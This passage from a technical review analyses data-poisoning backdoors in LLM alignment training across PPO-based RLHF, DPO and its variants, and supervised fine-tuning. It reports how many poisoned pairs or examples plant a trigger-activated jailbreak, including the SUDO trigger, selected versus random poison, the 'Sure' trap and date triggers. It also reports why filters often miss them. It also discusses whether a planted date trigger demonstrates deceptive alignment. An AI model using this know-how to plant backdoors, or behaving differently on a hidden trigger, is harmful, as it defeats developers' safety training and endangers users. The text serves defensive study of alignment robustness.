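In their summary of the paper, Rando and Tramèr also conclude that "RLHF can enable universal backdoors, but SFT cannot". They believed that PPO's ability to generalise spread the backdoor to new requests. To check, they trained 7-billion-parameter models on the 5% and 10% poisoned datasets with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone and ran the same test. The trigger did not produce a backdoor that carried over to unseen prompts, and they took this as confirmation that RLHF was responsible.

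The comparison is fair for this dataset, but the dataset is poorly suited to teaching refusal by imitation. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the chosen answer in each pair, and in the harmlessness data a chosen answer can be harmful if the rejected one was worse. The model is therefore trained on harmful answers after clean prompts as well as triggered ones, which makes SUDO a weak predictor of which kind of answer follows. A reward model instead learns from the difference between the two answers, which the label flip reverses completely.

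The models with only supervised fine-tuning were also less safe to begin with, as their lower baseline scores show. If a model often answers harmful questions without the trigger, adding the trigger can't increase its harmful answers as much. PPO may have made the backdoor's effect visible partly by making the answers without the trigger safer.

Later studies of supervised poisoning have found that backdoors can generalise widely. Sanderson and colleagues trained a backdoor that worked on over 90% of held-out harmful prompts before any preference training, using clean examples that contained consistent refusals. The claim that supervised fine-tuning cannot create a universal backdoor was therefore too broad, although the finding that it did not create one on the SUDO data still stands.

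The SUDO backdoor may also be less universal than it appears. Rando and Tramèr write that the trigger works for "prompts and topics not seen during training", and in the 5% runs it did work on unseen prompts. But they chose the conversations to poison at random, so the 2,100 poisoned pairs presumably covered most of the subjects in the dataset, and the test prompts came from the same collection. Only the murder experiment excluded whole topics from the poisoned data, and there the chat model generalised poorly. That experiment used a 3% poisoning rate, and the backdoor might have generalised better at a higher one. On the paper's evidence, though, the chat model's backdoor works across many topics mainly because the poisoned data covered a wide range of them.

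### How robust RLHF is

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attack and suggest that a 5% poisoning rate is probably impractical for a real attacker. They hypothesize that RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels because human annotators disagree so often, and that this tolerance may extend to malicious ones.

The paper's own results fit this explanation badly. Labels enter the process through the preference data, and the reward model trained on those data was easy to corrupt, because errors that share a trigger don't cancel out as scattered errors do. The resistance appeared later, in PPO, which has no human labels that could be noisy. The scarcity of harmful answers and triggered prompts explains the resistance better, and that protection depends on how a developer sets up PPO.

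The experiment made the attack easier than it might be in practice, mainly by assuming that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts. Rando and Tramèr took this practice from Anthropic's published method, but Anthropic also added generated prompts, bringing the total to about 506,000. At that size, 2,100 triggered prompts would make up 0.4% of the chat model's PPO prompts, compared with 5% in the experiment. If the rate matters more than the number, as the two-epoch run suggests it might, an attacker would need many more poisoned pairs.

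The experiment also had no checks for dishonest labels. Rando and Tramèr mention in passing the simple precaution of having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. The attacker could still insert the trigger but would have to rely on a stranger to choose the harmful answer.

The poison in the supervised fine-tuning data is a more awkward issue. In the main runs, the chat model had already been trained to imitate harmful answers after SUDO before PPO began. Even if this left no visible backdoor under greedy decoding, it could have made harmful answers uncommon rather than very rare, and PPO depends on that probability. It would also have shifted the reference point for the KL penalty, since PPO measures drift from this same poisoned model. Rando and Tramèr say the attack also works with clean fine-tuning data but give no figures, so it is unclear whether the required poisoning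 rate is still 5%. Their claim is in dispute, because when Sanderson and colleagues poisoned only the reward model's data in 2026, the attack almost never succeeded, even at 5%.

Poison in both stages is a realistic case, whichever result holds more generally. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) note that developers often use the same preference pairs for supervised fine-tuning and for the reward model, and frequently take them from public datasets. The effect of the pairs they injected persisted through reinforcement learning, though their aim was narrower, to make a model mention a chosen entity in a positive or negative light. An attacker who can insert whole pairs also controls the answers, unlike the SUDO annotator.

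Other features of the experiment may have made the attack harder than it would be in practice. The preference data did not come from the LLaMA-2 models under attack, whereas a real annotator would see the target model's own answers and could learn which requests it tends to fulfil. Such prompts would give PPO more harmful answers to reinforce. If the developer collected new comparisons during training, the attacker could also keep rewarding the behaviour as it developed. But honest annotators would also rate the newer answers, and they might notice that the model had started to behave strangely.

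The models behaved strangely often enough to complicate the results. Rando and Tramèr describe RLHF as brittle and report that it sometimes produced empty replies or very long, repetitive ones. One model responded to a triggered request by repeating the same two words until it ran out of space. Another printed what it presented as a company executive's contact details, then apologised that it was unable to provide them. To limit these failures, they added degenerate text to the reward model's training data as rejected answers and tuned the KL penalty and the length of training. They argue that the remaining failures do not affect their main result, because the models still maximise the reward. This argument is reasonable support for the claim that the trigger changes behaviour, but it is less convincing for the exact threshold, because the KL penalty and the length of training also affect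 how easily a model learns a backdoor.

Whether 5% is impractical depends on how the labelling is divided. It seems like a lot for one dishonest person to contribute when thousands of anonymous workers share the job. But Anthropic found that its most prolific contributors, roughly 20 people, had produced about 80% of the data, an average of 4% each.

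## Direct preference optimization: poisoning without a separate reward model

In the SUDO experiment, most of the resistance to poisoning came from PPO, because the chat model had to write a harmful answer before training could reinforce it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no such step, because it trains the chat model directly on the preference pairs. In experiments, an attacker who can work out which pairs matter most needs far less poison than with PPO, but one who flips pairs at random seems to need about as much.

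### How a flipped pair acts on the chat model

DPO starts from the previous section's formula for the best possible solution to PPO's penalised objective. Solving it for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss, and what remains is the DPO objective:

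$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer, and it replaces the reward model's score. The gradient, which determines each training step, is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

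The bracketed term makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front of it is the same gradient weight as in reward-model training. Before the first step, the model is identical to $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether or not its label was flipped.

The simplified case from the previous section, in which the chat model gives either a harmful answer with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$ or a safe one, shows what changes. Under PPO the pull towards the harmful answer was $p(1-p)\Delta$, so it almost vanished when harmful answers were rare. Under DPO, a flipped pair with a triggered prompt pulls with a strength of

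$$\beta\, \sigma\big(-\beta(\theta - \theta_0)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the starting value of $\theta$. At the start this equals $\beta/2$ whatever $p$ is. The harmful answer is already in the dataset, so the model need not produce it first. The pull also lasts. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.29 when the harmful answer has gone from 1% to 99%.

Poisoning DPO also does not require the assumption that Rando and Tramèr call crucial, that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for PPO. DPO trains the chat model directly on each prompt and its two answers, so the model always trains on the trigger.

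Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyzed a simplified model whose log-probabilities depend linearly on its parameters. They proved that flipping one label shifts the gradient by the same amount throughout training, because the weights of a correct and a flipped label always add up to 1, like the 0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier reward model example. In a real neural network, the shift varies as the parameters change.

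### Random poison and selected poison

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, repeated the SUDO attack with DPO on the same dataset, harmless-base. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, and trained them with LoRA, a common way to save compute by training only a small set of added weights. They poisoned random pairs in some runs and, in others, pairs selected for their influence on training, which they estimated with a copy of the target model already trained on the clean data.

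They tested each model on 200 prompts and measured harm in two ways. GPT-4 rated the triggered answers from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model fully complies). A rating of 3 means the model engages with the request without any precautions but writes nothing flagrantly prohibited. A clean reward model also scored the answers with and without the trigger, and the gap between the two scores measures the trigger's effect. The table gives the results for Llama 2 after five epochs of DPO.

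| Poisoned share of harmless-base | Poisoned pairs | GPT-4 rating, random | GPT-4 rating, selected | Reward gap, random | Reward gap, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | about 425 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | about 2,100 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

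By GPT-4's rating, 212 selected pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. The paper's headline claim, that DPO can be poisoned with 0.5% of the data while PPO requires at least 4%, is based on this result. That comparison changes both the training method and the choice of pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues themselves say that both methods require 4–5% when the pairs are random. They also trained one model with each method on data with 10% random poison, and the two performed similarly. The shorter conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), omits that conclusion and states that DPO is easily poisoned "as opposed to PPO".

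The 0.5% figure also applies only to Llama 2 after long training. After two epochs, 212 selected pairs raised Llama 2's rating only to 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random pairs. In Mistral, 0.5% selected poison produced a reward gap of 1.62 after five epochs, below the 3.01 produced by 4% random poison. The corresponding gaps in Gemma were 2.49 and 5.25. Mistral and Gemma both needed about 1% selected poison to reach or approach the effect of 4% random poison. Gemma was by far the easiest to poison with random pairs. At 4%, its gap was 4.72 after two epochs, compared with 0.41 for Llama 2.

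An average rating of 3.42 could mean that nearly every answer was mildly bad, or that the model refused some requests and fully answered others. The paper reports no attack success rate that would distinguish the two. For random poison at 5%, the paper's table also lists the same rating, 2.93, after two, four and five epochs, although the reward gap doubled over that time. The repeated rating may be a copying error.

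It is not settled why selection helps so much under DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it from carefully chosen poison, and they cite Rando and Tramèr's failure to gain anything from selection. That evidence is thin, since the SUDO study reports little about its one chat model with selected poison. Another likely reason is that many pairs in harmless-base contain two evasive answers or two harmful ones. Flipping such a pair does not train the chat model to favour a harmful reply over a safe one, so an attacker who chooses pairs at random wastes much of the effort.

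Selection requires access to most of the preference dataset and to a model trained on clean data, either the target model or one similar enough to stand in for it. An attacker who publishes a dataset for use with a well-known open model might have both, but a crowdworker who contributes a few hundred comparisons to a private project has neither.

Pairs selected using a substitute model may not work well enough on the target model. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential pairs for each of their three models. In the top 0.5%, Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. The 22% overlap is far above the 0.5% expected by chance, but it is only about 47 pairs, and poisoning 0.1% of the data, or 43 selected pairs, had no clear effect on any model tested at that rate. The researchers did not poison one model with pairs selected on another,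 so pairs outside the shared set might still do some damage.

The trigger mattered more than how the poisoned pairs were selected. Even random poison with a trigger worked better than selected poison without one. Without a trigger, the attacker has to make the model harmful on every prompt. In Mistral, this took flipping a selected 25% of the pairs, which had the same effect as flipping 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether someone has altered the prompts, which is a much narrower task than checking every judgement.

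### Training time and the strength of the penalty

More training strengthened the backdoor. With 4% of the data poisoned at random, the reward gap in Llama 2 grew from 0.41 after two epochs to 1.67 after three and 3.09 after four, then levelled off. Rando and Tramèr had found the same tendency with PPO, where a second epoch was enough to make the attack succeed with 3% of the data poisoned.

A lower $\beta$ also made the models more vulnerable. In DPO, $\beta$ determines how far the model has to move from its starting point to fit a label. For one answer's implicit reward to exceed the other's by 2, the log-odds between them must change by $2/\beta$, which is 2 if $\beta$ is 1 and 20 if $\beta$ is 0.1. The flipped pairs therefore keep changing the model for much longer at the smaller value.

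Yang and colleagues' theory appears to predict the opposite. In their model, the shift from each flip is proportional to $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes flips weaker and the attacker may need more of them. Two differences probably explain the conflict. Their version of DPO has an extra term that holds the parameters near their starting values. This term doesn't shrink with $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ weakens all the labels relative to it. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained with the RMSprop optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. A smaller $\beta$ then hardly shortens the steps, but the model still has to move further to fit the labels. For a developer who trains in the ordinary way, the measured effect is the better guide. It suggests that a larger $\beta$ gives some protection but also makes the model learn less from the honest labels.

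### How far the results extend to other models and goals

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on clean examples, then trained it with DPO for one epoch on partly poisoned preference data. All the poison was therefore in the preference pairs, unlike in the main SUDO runs.

The benchmark has two kinds of attack. "Content injection" makes the model mention a chosen name or subject, such as Tesla or immigration, after the trigger. For this attack, Fu and colleagues poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF, or about 4,800 pairs. "Alignment deterioration" makes the answers worse in one respect: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. For this attack, they poisoned 5% of UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, or 3,098 pairs. They measured the deterioration as the drop in the average score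 from an independent reward model.

The trigger lowered every model's average score across the four qualities by 13 to 33 points. Helpfulness fell the most, by 21 to 58 points, while honesty fell by at most 12. Without the trigger, most models scored within about two points of their clean versions.

These tests provide less evidence about refusal than the name "alignment deterioration" suggests. None of the four qualities is harmlessness, and the tests do not count how many harmful requests a model answers. If the trigger made a model refuse every request, the attack on helpfulness would count as successful, even though this is the opposite of a jailbreak. The tests do show that DPO can teach a model to reverse a broad quality of its answers when the trigger appears, even if its supervised fine-tuning was clean.

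In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fu and colleagues used flipped pairs from HH-RLHF to attack the harmlessness of Llama 2 7B. The trigger lowered the model's safety score by 22.7 points, while without it the score stayed within one point of the clean model's. The score is an average, so the drop can't be converted into a share of harmful requests answered. By contrast, Sanderson and colleagues found that with PPO, poisoning only the reward model's data almost never produced a working backdoor. The two studies used different models and measures, so this comparison only suggests that DPO is more exposed when the poison is confined to preference data.

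### Other methods that learn directly from preferences

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024), a workshop paper, applies the SUDO attack to DPO and three closely related methods, and questions the robustness of all four. Identity preference optimization (IPO) pushes the two answers apart only until they reach a fixed gap. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single answers labeled good or bad instead of pairs. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) combines imitation of the chosen answer with a penalty on the rejected one in a single stage, without a reference model.

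The harmlessness experiment in *PoisonBench* puts numbers on DPO, IPO and three further variants, all with Llama 2 7B.

| Method | How it differs from DPO | Drop in safety score after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | | 22.7 |
| SimPO | No reference model; adjusts for the length of answers | 22.2 |
| SLiC-HF | Stops at a set gap; also imitates the chosen answer | 19.6 |
| rDPO | Corrects for an assumed share of randomly flipped labels | 19.4 |
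| IPO | Aims at a fixed gap between the answers | 15.9 |

IPO was designed to fix a known weakness of DPO. If every label for a kind of prompt favours the same kind of answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, so training has no natural stopping point. Poisoned pairs with a shared trigger are an extreme case, because they all favour the harmful answer. IPO penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small, which is consistent with its better result here. The protection is modest, though. When the attack targeted helpfulness instead, IPO again lost the least after the trigger, but its score without the trigger differed from the clean model's by 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

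rDPO is designed to handle noisy labels, but its results under poisoning differed little from DPO's. Its loss of helpfulness was half a point larger and its loss of harmlessness about three points smaller, which hardly supports Fu and colleagues' claim that rDPO is more vulnerable. The method assumes that errors are spread evenly over the data, and that assumption fails when all of them share a trigger.

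### Model size, dose and unfamiliar triggers

Larger models were not reliably more resistant to content injection. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the trigger raised the rate at which models used the chosen name by an average of 8 percentage points at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 at 7 billion, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, the increase fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion, and the trigger had little effect on either Yi-1.5 model. The effect also varied by name within a single model. In Llama 2 7B, the attack raised mentions of Tesla by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96.

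For alignment deterioration, the pattern is more regular than Fu and colleagues suggest. In all six families with models of more than one size, the larger model lost more points on average, in large part because it started with a higher score. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the helpfulness score fell from 46 to about 10 after the trigger for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, and from 65 to about 12 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored higher both before and after the trigger, so it would be misleading to call it weaker because it lost more points.

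Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for content injection from 0.01% to 5% of HH-RLHF and found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rises roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, their equation is

$$\log f = 143.37\,\rho - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla and $\rho$ the poisoned share of the dataset, both as fractions. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation gives 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

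*PoisonBench* concludes from this relation that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. But the equation predicts little change at low poisoning rates, where the first 0.5% adds less than one mention per thousand answers. Growth is slow at first and then steep, which can look like a threshold. The fit can't hold everywhere, since the equation for Trump in the same model gives 189% at a rate of 3%, when the measured figure was about 86%. It also concerns inserted names, so it gives no basis for predicting when a model will stop refusing. Still, the shape of the curve makes the sudden appearance of the SUDO backdoor around 5% less surprising.

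A backdoor can respond to triggers that never appeared in the poisoned data. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues added a line with the current year to every prompt. The clean examples had 2022 or 2023, and the poisoned ones, 3% of the total, had 2024 or 2025. Llama 3 8B then scored about 63 for helpfulness on prompts dated 2020 to 2023 and about 27 on those dated 2024 and 2025. On prompts dated 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data, it scored 28 and 32. It had evidently learned something like "after 2023" instead of memorising two dates. Version numbers gave a similar result.

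Fu and colleagues read too much into this result when they present it as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well in training and differently once in use. They planted the rule themselves, and a model can follow a planted rule about dates without detecting whether it is in training. The experiment also required control over the clean prompts, all of which included a year, so an ordinary annotator could not reproduce it.

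Exact wording mattered more for ordinary phrases. Replacing the trigger phrase with any of six paraphrases reduced the loss of helpfulness in Llama 3 8B from 48 points to between 2 and 19. Developers who blocked only the exact phrase would leave weaker versions of the backdoor in place, but those searching for an unknown trigger might notice a change in the model's behavior without finding the precise words.

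The choice of trigger also affected how vulnerable a model seemed. In Llama 3 8B, the attack raised the frequency of the name Tesla by 5 to 97 percentage points, depending on which of eight triggers was used. The trigger phrase used in the 22-model comparison was among the least effective, so low figures in that comparison are weak evidence that a model is safe. Rando and Tramèr found no such spread among their seven triggers, but they compared reward models, which needed far less poisoned data.

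### Attempts to filter out the poison or repair the model

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested three methods for detecting poisoned training examples, and none separated the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, even when 5% of the pairs were poisoned. The methods come from research on image classifiers. One looks for unusual internal representations, another for clusters of unusual gradients, and the third for examples with a high loss.

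The last method probably failed because a high loss marks pairs that are hard to fit, and a shared trigger makes poisoned pairs easy to fit. Removing the 10% of pairs with the *lowest* loss caught about 60% of the selected poison in Mistral, but it missed most of the random poison and would also discard thousands of clean pairs.

A stricter filter worked in *PoisonBench*. When Fu and colleagues kept only the tenth of UltraFeedback that scored highest for following instructions, the trigger's effect on helpfulness fell from 48 to 8 points in Llama 3 8B and from 50 to 6 in Qwen 1.5 14B. But this filter discards nine-tenths of the data, and I doubt the result would carry over to harmful requests. In a poisoned safety dataset, the answer falsely marked as preferred is the one that complies, so selecting for instruction-following might keep the poison and remove legitimate refusals.

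Fu and colleagues also screened the finished models' outputs with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The screening made almost no difference, but their attack produced unhelpful answers, which Llama Guard is not designed to detect. The test does not show how well output screening would work against a jailbreak backdoor, which produces the kind of harmful text the filter is designed to detect.

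A developer who had the trigger or the poisoned examples could easily repair the model with further training, but finding either is difficult. A poisoned Llama 3 8B mentioned Trump 7,397 times in 8,552 test answers. Further fine-tuning on triggered prompts with normal answers reduced the count to 18, and training against the poisoned answers reduced it to zero.

### Learning the preference without changing the answers

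DPO removes PPO's sampling step, but a gap remains between a model's preferences and the text it generates. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Their paper is mainly about poisoned datasets that developers have a reason to adopt because they raise a model's benchmark scores, but an appendix tests whether such an attack also works through DPO.

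The experiment used publicly available versions of Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that had already had supervised fine-tuning on HH-RLHF. Each model then received one epoch of DPO with 10% poisoned pairs. The trigger was a topic, artificial intelligence, instead of a word. When a prompt concerned AI, the model was meant to express a negative opinion of it without being asked. Each poisoned pair contained a slanted answer, labelled as chosen, and a similar answer without the slant, labelled as rejected.

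| | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs on which the slanted answer was more probable, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that received a slanted answer, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models had learned the falsified preference almost perfectly, yet Qwen wrote a slanted answer to only one in fourteen new prompts. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO's objective compares two answers and does not directly make the chosen one likely.

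An example with $\beta = 0.1$ shows how this can happen. Any particular 50-word reply has a tiny probability. Suppose that a model starts with a probability of $e^{-80}$ for the plain reply and $e^{-85}$ for the slanted one, and that training lowers these to $e^{-95}$ and $e^{-90}$. The loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31 and the slanted reply is now more probable than the plain one, but it is less probable than it was before training. The model may write something else instead, and on a subject like AI many neutral replies are possible.

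Refusal may be easier to undo than neutrality. When an attacker swaps the preferred and rejected answers to a harmful request, DPO makes the safe answer less likely. A model with little other safety training may well comply once it stops refusing, so making safe answers less likely could be enough even if the particular harmful answer in the dataset becomes only slightly more likely. That would explain why Pathmanathan and colleagues got clearly harmful answers to new prompts with a lower poisoning rate than the one in the AI experiment. Longer training may also have contributed, since they trained for up to five epochs and their results for Llama 2 were much weaker after only two. Wu and colleagues ran each configuration once, with a broad subject as the trigger, so their results don't establish 7% or 30% as the limit of what DPO can transmit.

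Their explanation does fit a comparison in *PoisonBench*. Fu and colleagues moved the content-injection poison from the preference data to the supervised fine-tuning data, where training raises the probability of the poisoned text itself. In Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the chosen names' frequency rose by an average of 4 percentage points with the poison in the preference data and 86 with it in the fine-tuning data. The corresponding increases were 43 and 95 points in Llama 3 8B, and 82 and 97 in Qwen 1.5 14B.

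## Supervised fine-tuning: how few poisoned examples suffice

Supervised fine-tuning lets an attacker write the harmful answer as well as the prompt, and the model is trained to reproduce that answer. In most experiments that measured compliance with harmful requests, a few dozen to a few hundred poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor, and adding harmless data hardly changed that number. A November 2026 study found cases in which harmless data made the poison more effective.

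### Why imitation is easy to poison

Supervised fine-tuning lowers $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ for each example answer. Take again the simplified case in which a model answers a triggered prompt harmfully with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$. If the attacker has supplied the harmful answer as the one to imitate, the pull towards it is

$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta}\big(-\log \sigma(\theta)\big) = 1 - p$$

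The pull is 0.99 when the model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and 0.01 when it gives that answer 99% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning therefore gives the largest correction to a model that reliably refuses, whereas under PPO the pull nearly vanished when harmful answers were rare.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, though their aim was narrower than a jailbreak. They fine-tuned T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten sets of classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic. Each set had about 500 examples. They put a total of 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of the sets. These were negative texts that mentioned James Bond, an arbitrary trigger, and were labeled positive.

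Wan and colleagues then tested the models on negative texts about James Bond from thirteen datasets that were not in the training data. The models with 3 and 11 billion parameters labelled nearly all of these texts positive, without losing accuracy on other texts. The researchers estimated that they would need about 100 poisoned examples, roughly 2% of the training set. The attack could work even when the poisoned examples were correctly labelled, so a person checking the data would have no reason to reject them.

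The backdoor also worked on new tasks, but it only changed labels or, in a second experiment, produced broken output. Neither result shows that a trigger can undo a model's refusals.

### A fixed number instead of a fixed share

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested refusals directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on mixtures of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Most of each mixture was ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The rest were harmful questions, half paired with refusals and half containing a trigger phrase and paired with compliant answers.

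Souly and colleagues had a language model write the questions, starting from a published benchmark of harmful requests. They kept only the questions that the original Llama model refused, and removed training questions that resembled the test questions. They mixed the poisoned examples randomly into the data, trained for one epoch, and repeated each setting five times. GPT-4o judged whether the answers complied.

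The success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results with a fitted equation, where $k$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the whole training set:

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

The exponent shrinks rapidly as $k$ grows, and $n$ then stops mattering. The values in the table are predictions from the equation, not separate measurements.

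| Poisoned examples | Share of 1,000 | ASR with 1,000 | Share of 100,000 | ASR with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19% | 0.01% | 7% |
| 20 | 2% | 61% | 0.02% | 49% |
| 30 | 3% | 80% | 0.03% | 76% |
| 50 | 5% | 86% | 0.05% | 85% |

According to the equation, an attacker needs about 17 poisoned examples in a training set of 1,000 to reach a 50% success rate, and about 20, only three more, in a set 100 times larger. Souly and colleagues caution that other equations would fit about as well, so extrapolating far beyond the training set sizes they tested is unsafe.

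A poisoning rate is a misleading measure of the attacker's effort. A fixed 250 examples is 2.5% of a training set of 10,000, but 0.25% of 100,000 and 0.025% of a million. If the attack required 2.5%, poisoning a training set of a million would take 25,000 examples, so a large dataset would offer some protection. But if 250 are enough at any size, a larger dataset offers no such protection and makes the poisoned examples harder to find.

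Some simple accounting helps to explain why the share matters so little. Training proceeds in steps, each of which averages the corrections from a small batch of $B$ examples and multiplies the result by the learning rate $\eta$. In a single pass over the data, $k$ poisoned examples with corrections $g_1, \dots, g_k$ therefore contribute

$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_k)$$

The number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the size of the dataset. Clean examples do not contain the trigger, so they have little influence on what the model does after seeing it. Adding more of them therefore does little to undo the poison's effect, even though the extra training steps between poisoned examples could in principle do so.

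The formula also implies that a higher learning rate reduces the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success at the lowest learning rate, and 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. This reduction is smaller than the formula implies, probably in part because modern training algorithms rescale each step.

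At a fixed learning rate, the German backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The backdoor for harmful requests also worked in GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the amount of clean data also made little difference. It took more poisoned examples than in Llama, but the reasons are hard to establish because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service trains the model.

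The Llama backdoor was well hidden. One model, trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests with the trigger and refused all of them without it. It also refused 93% of requests that ended with a similar phrase. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but a model fine-tuned the same way without poison fell to 50%. A developer who noticed the drop would have correctly blamed the fine-tuning data in general rather than the poison.

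The experiment did not dilute the poison with extra refusals, as a real developer would. Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned examples and enlarged the dataset with harmless instructions. A model with 50 poisoned examples among 100,000 thus saw only 50 harmful questions followed by a refusal, whereas a developer doing safety training might include thousands. The finding also only applies to poison scattered at random. When Souly and colleagues put all of it at the start or the end of training, the number of poisoned examples needed changed considerably.

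There is also too little evidence to apply the rule to PPO. Rando and Tramèr's two-epoch run gave weak evidence against it, and PPO's clean prompts can make harmful answers too rare to reinforce.

The same rule held in pretraining, but for a simpler behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, the largest on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes these as simple backdoors for low-stakes behaviour. The researchers could not use a jailbreak backdoor because a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to refuse anything.

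Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, later found a similar result for classifiers that screen a chat model's conversations for harmful content. A small, nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to install a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set. A developer who relies on such a classifier to catch a poisoned chat model therefore also has to protect the classifier's training data.

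Larger models seem to need no more poisoned examples than smaller ones, and may need fewer. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many errors in the 3-billion-parameter model as in the 770-million-parameter one. Gleave, Pelrine, Dillon Bowen and others fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on partly poisoned data and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible. One plausible reason is that larger models learn more from each example, including poisoned ones.

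### Poison without a harmful answer

All of Souly and colleagues' poisoned fine-tuning examples for harmful requests contained a harmful answer, which a developer could look for. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) replaced that answer with the single word "Sure", paired with a harmful request and a trigger word. The rest of their data consisted of ordinary instructions and as many harmful requests with refusals as poisoned examples. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples, including 5 to 250 poisoned ones, and tested each model on 100 new harmful requests that the original model had refused.

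As the number of poisoned examples increased from 20 to 50, the models came to answer nearly 100% of triggered requests with "Sure". With more than about 50, they followed it with unsafe content in 60–80% of cases, although no answer in the fine-tuning data contained such content. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the rate without the trigger stayed below 15%. Dataset size made little difference, as in the experiments with harmful answers.

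A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so the probability of this outcome is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{unsafe answer} \mid x) \approx P(\text{“Sure”} \mid x)\; \times\; P(\text{unsafe continuation} \mid x, \text{“Sure”})$$

The poison raises the chance that the model begins by agreeing from almost zero to almost one. The chance that it then fulfils the request was probably high already, because in the text that models learn from, a person who agrees to a request usually goes on to fulfil it. Tan and colleagues describe the trigger word as a gate that switches the model from refusal to compliance. On this account, the attacker adds no harmful knowledge, because the model already has it and safety training has mainly taught the model to begin its answer with a refusal.

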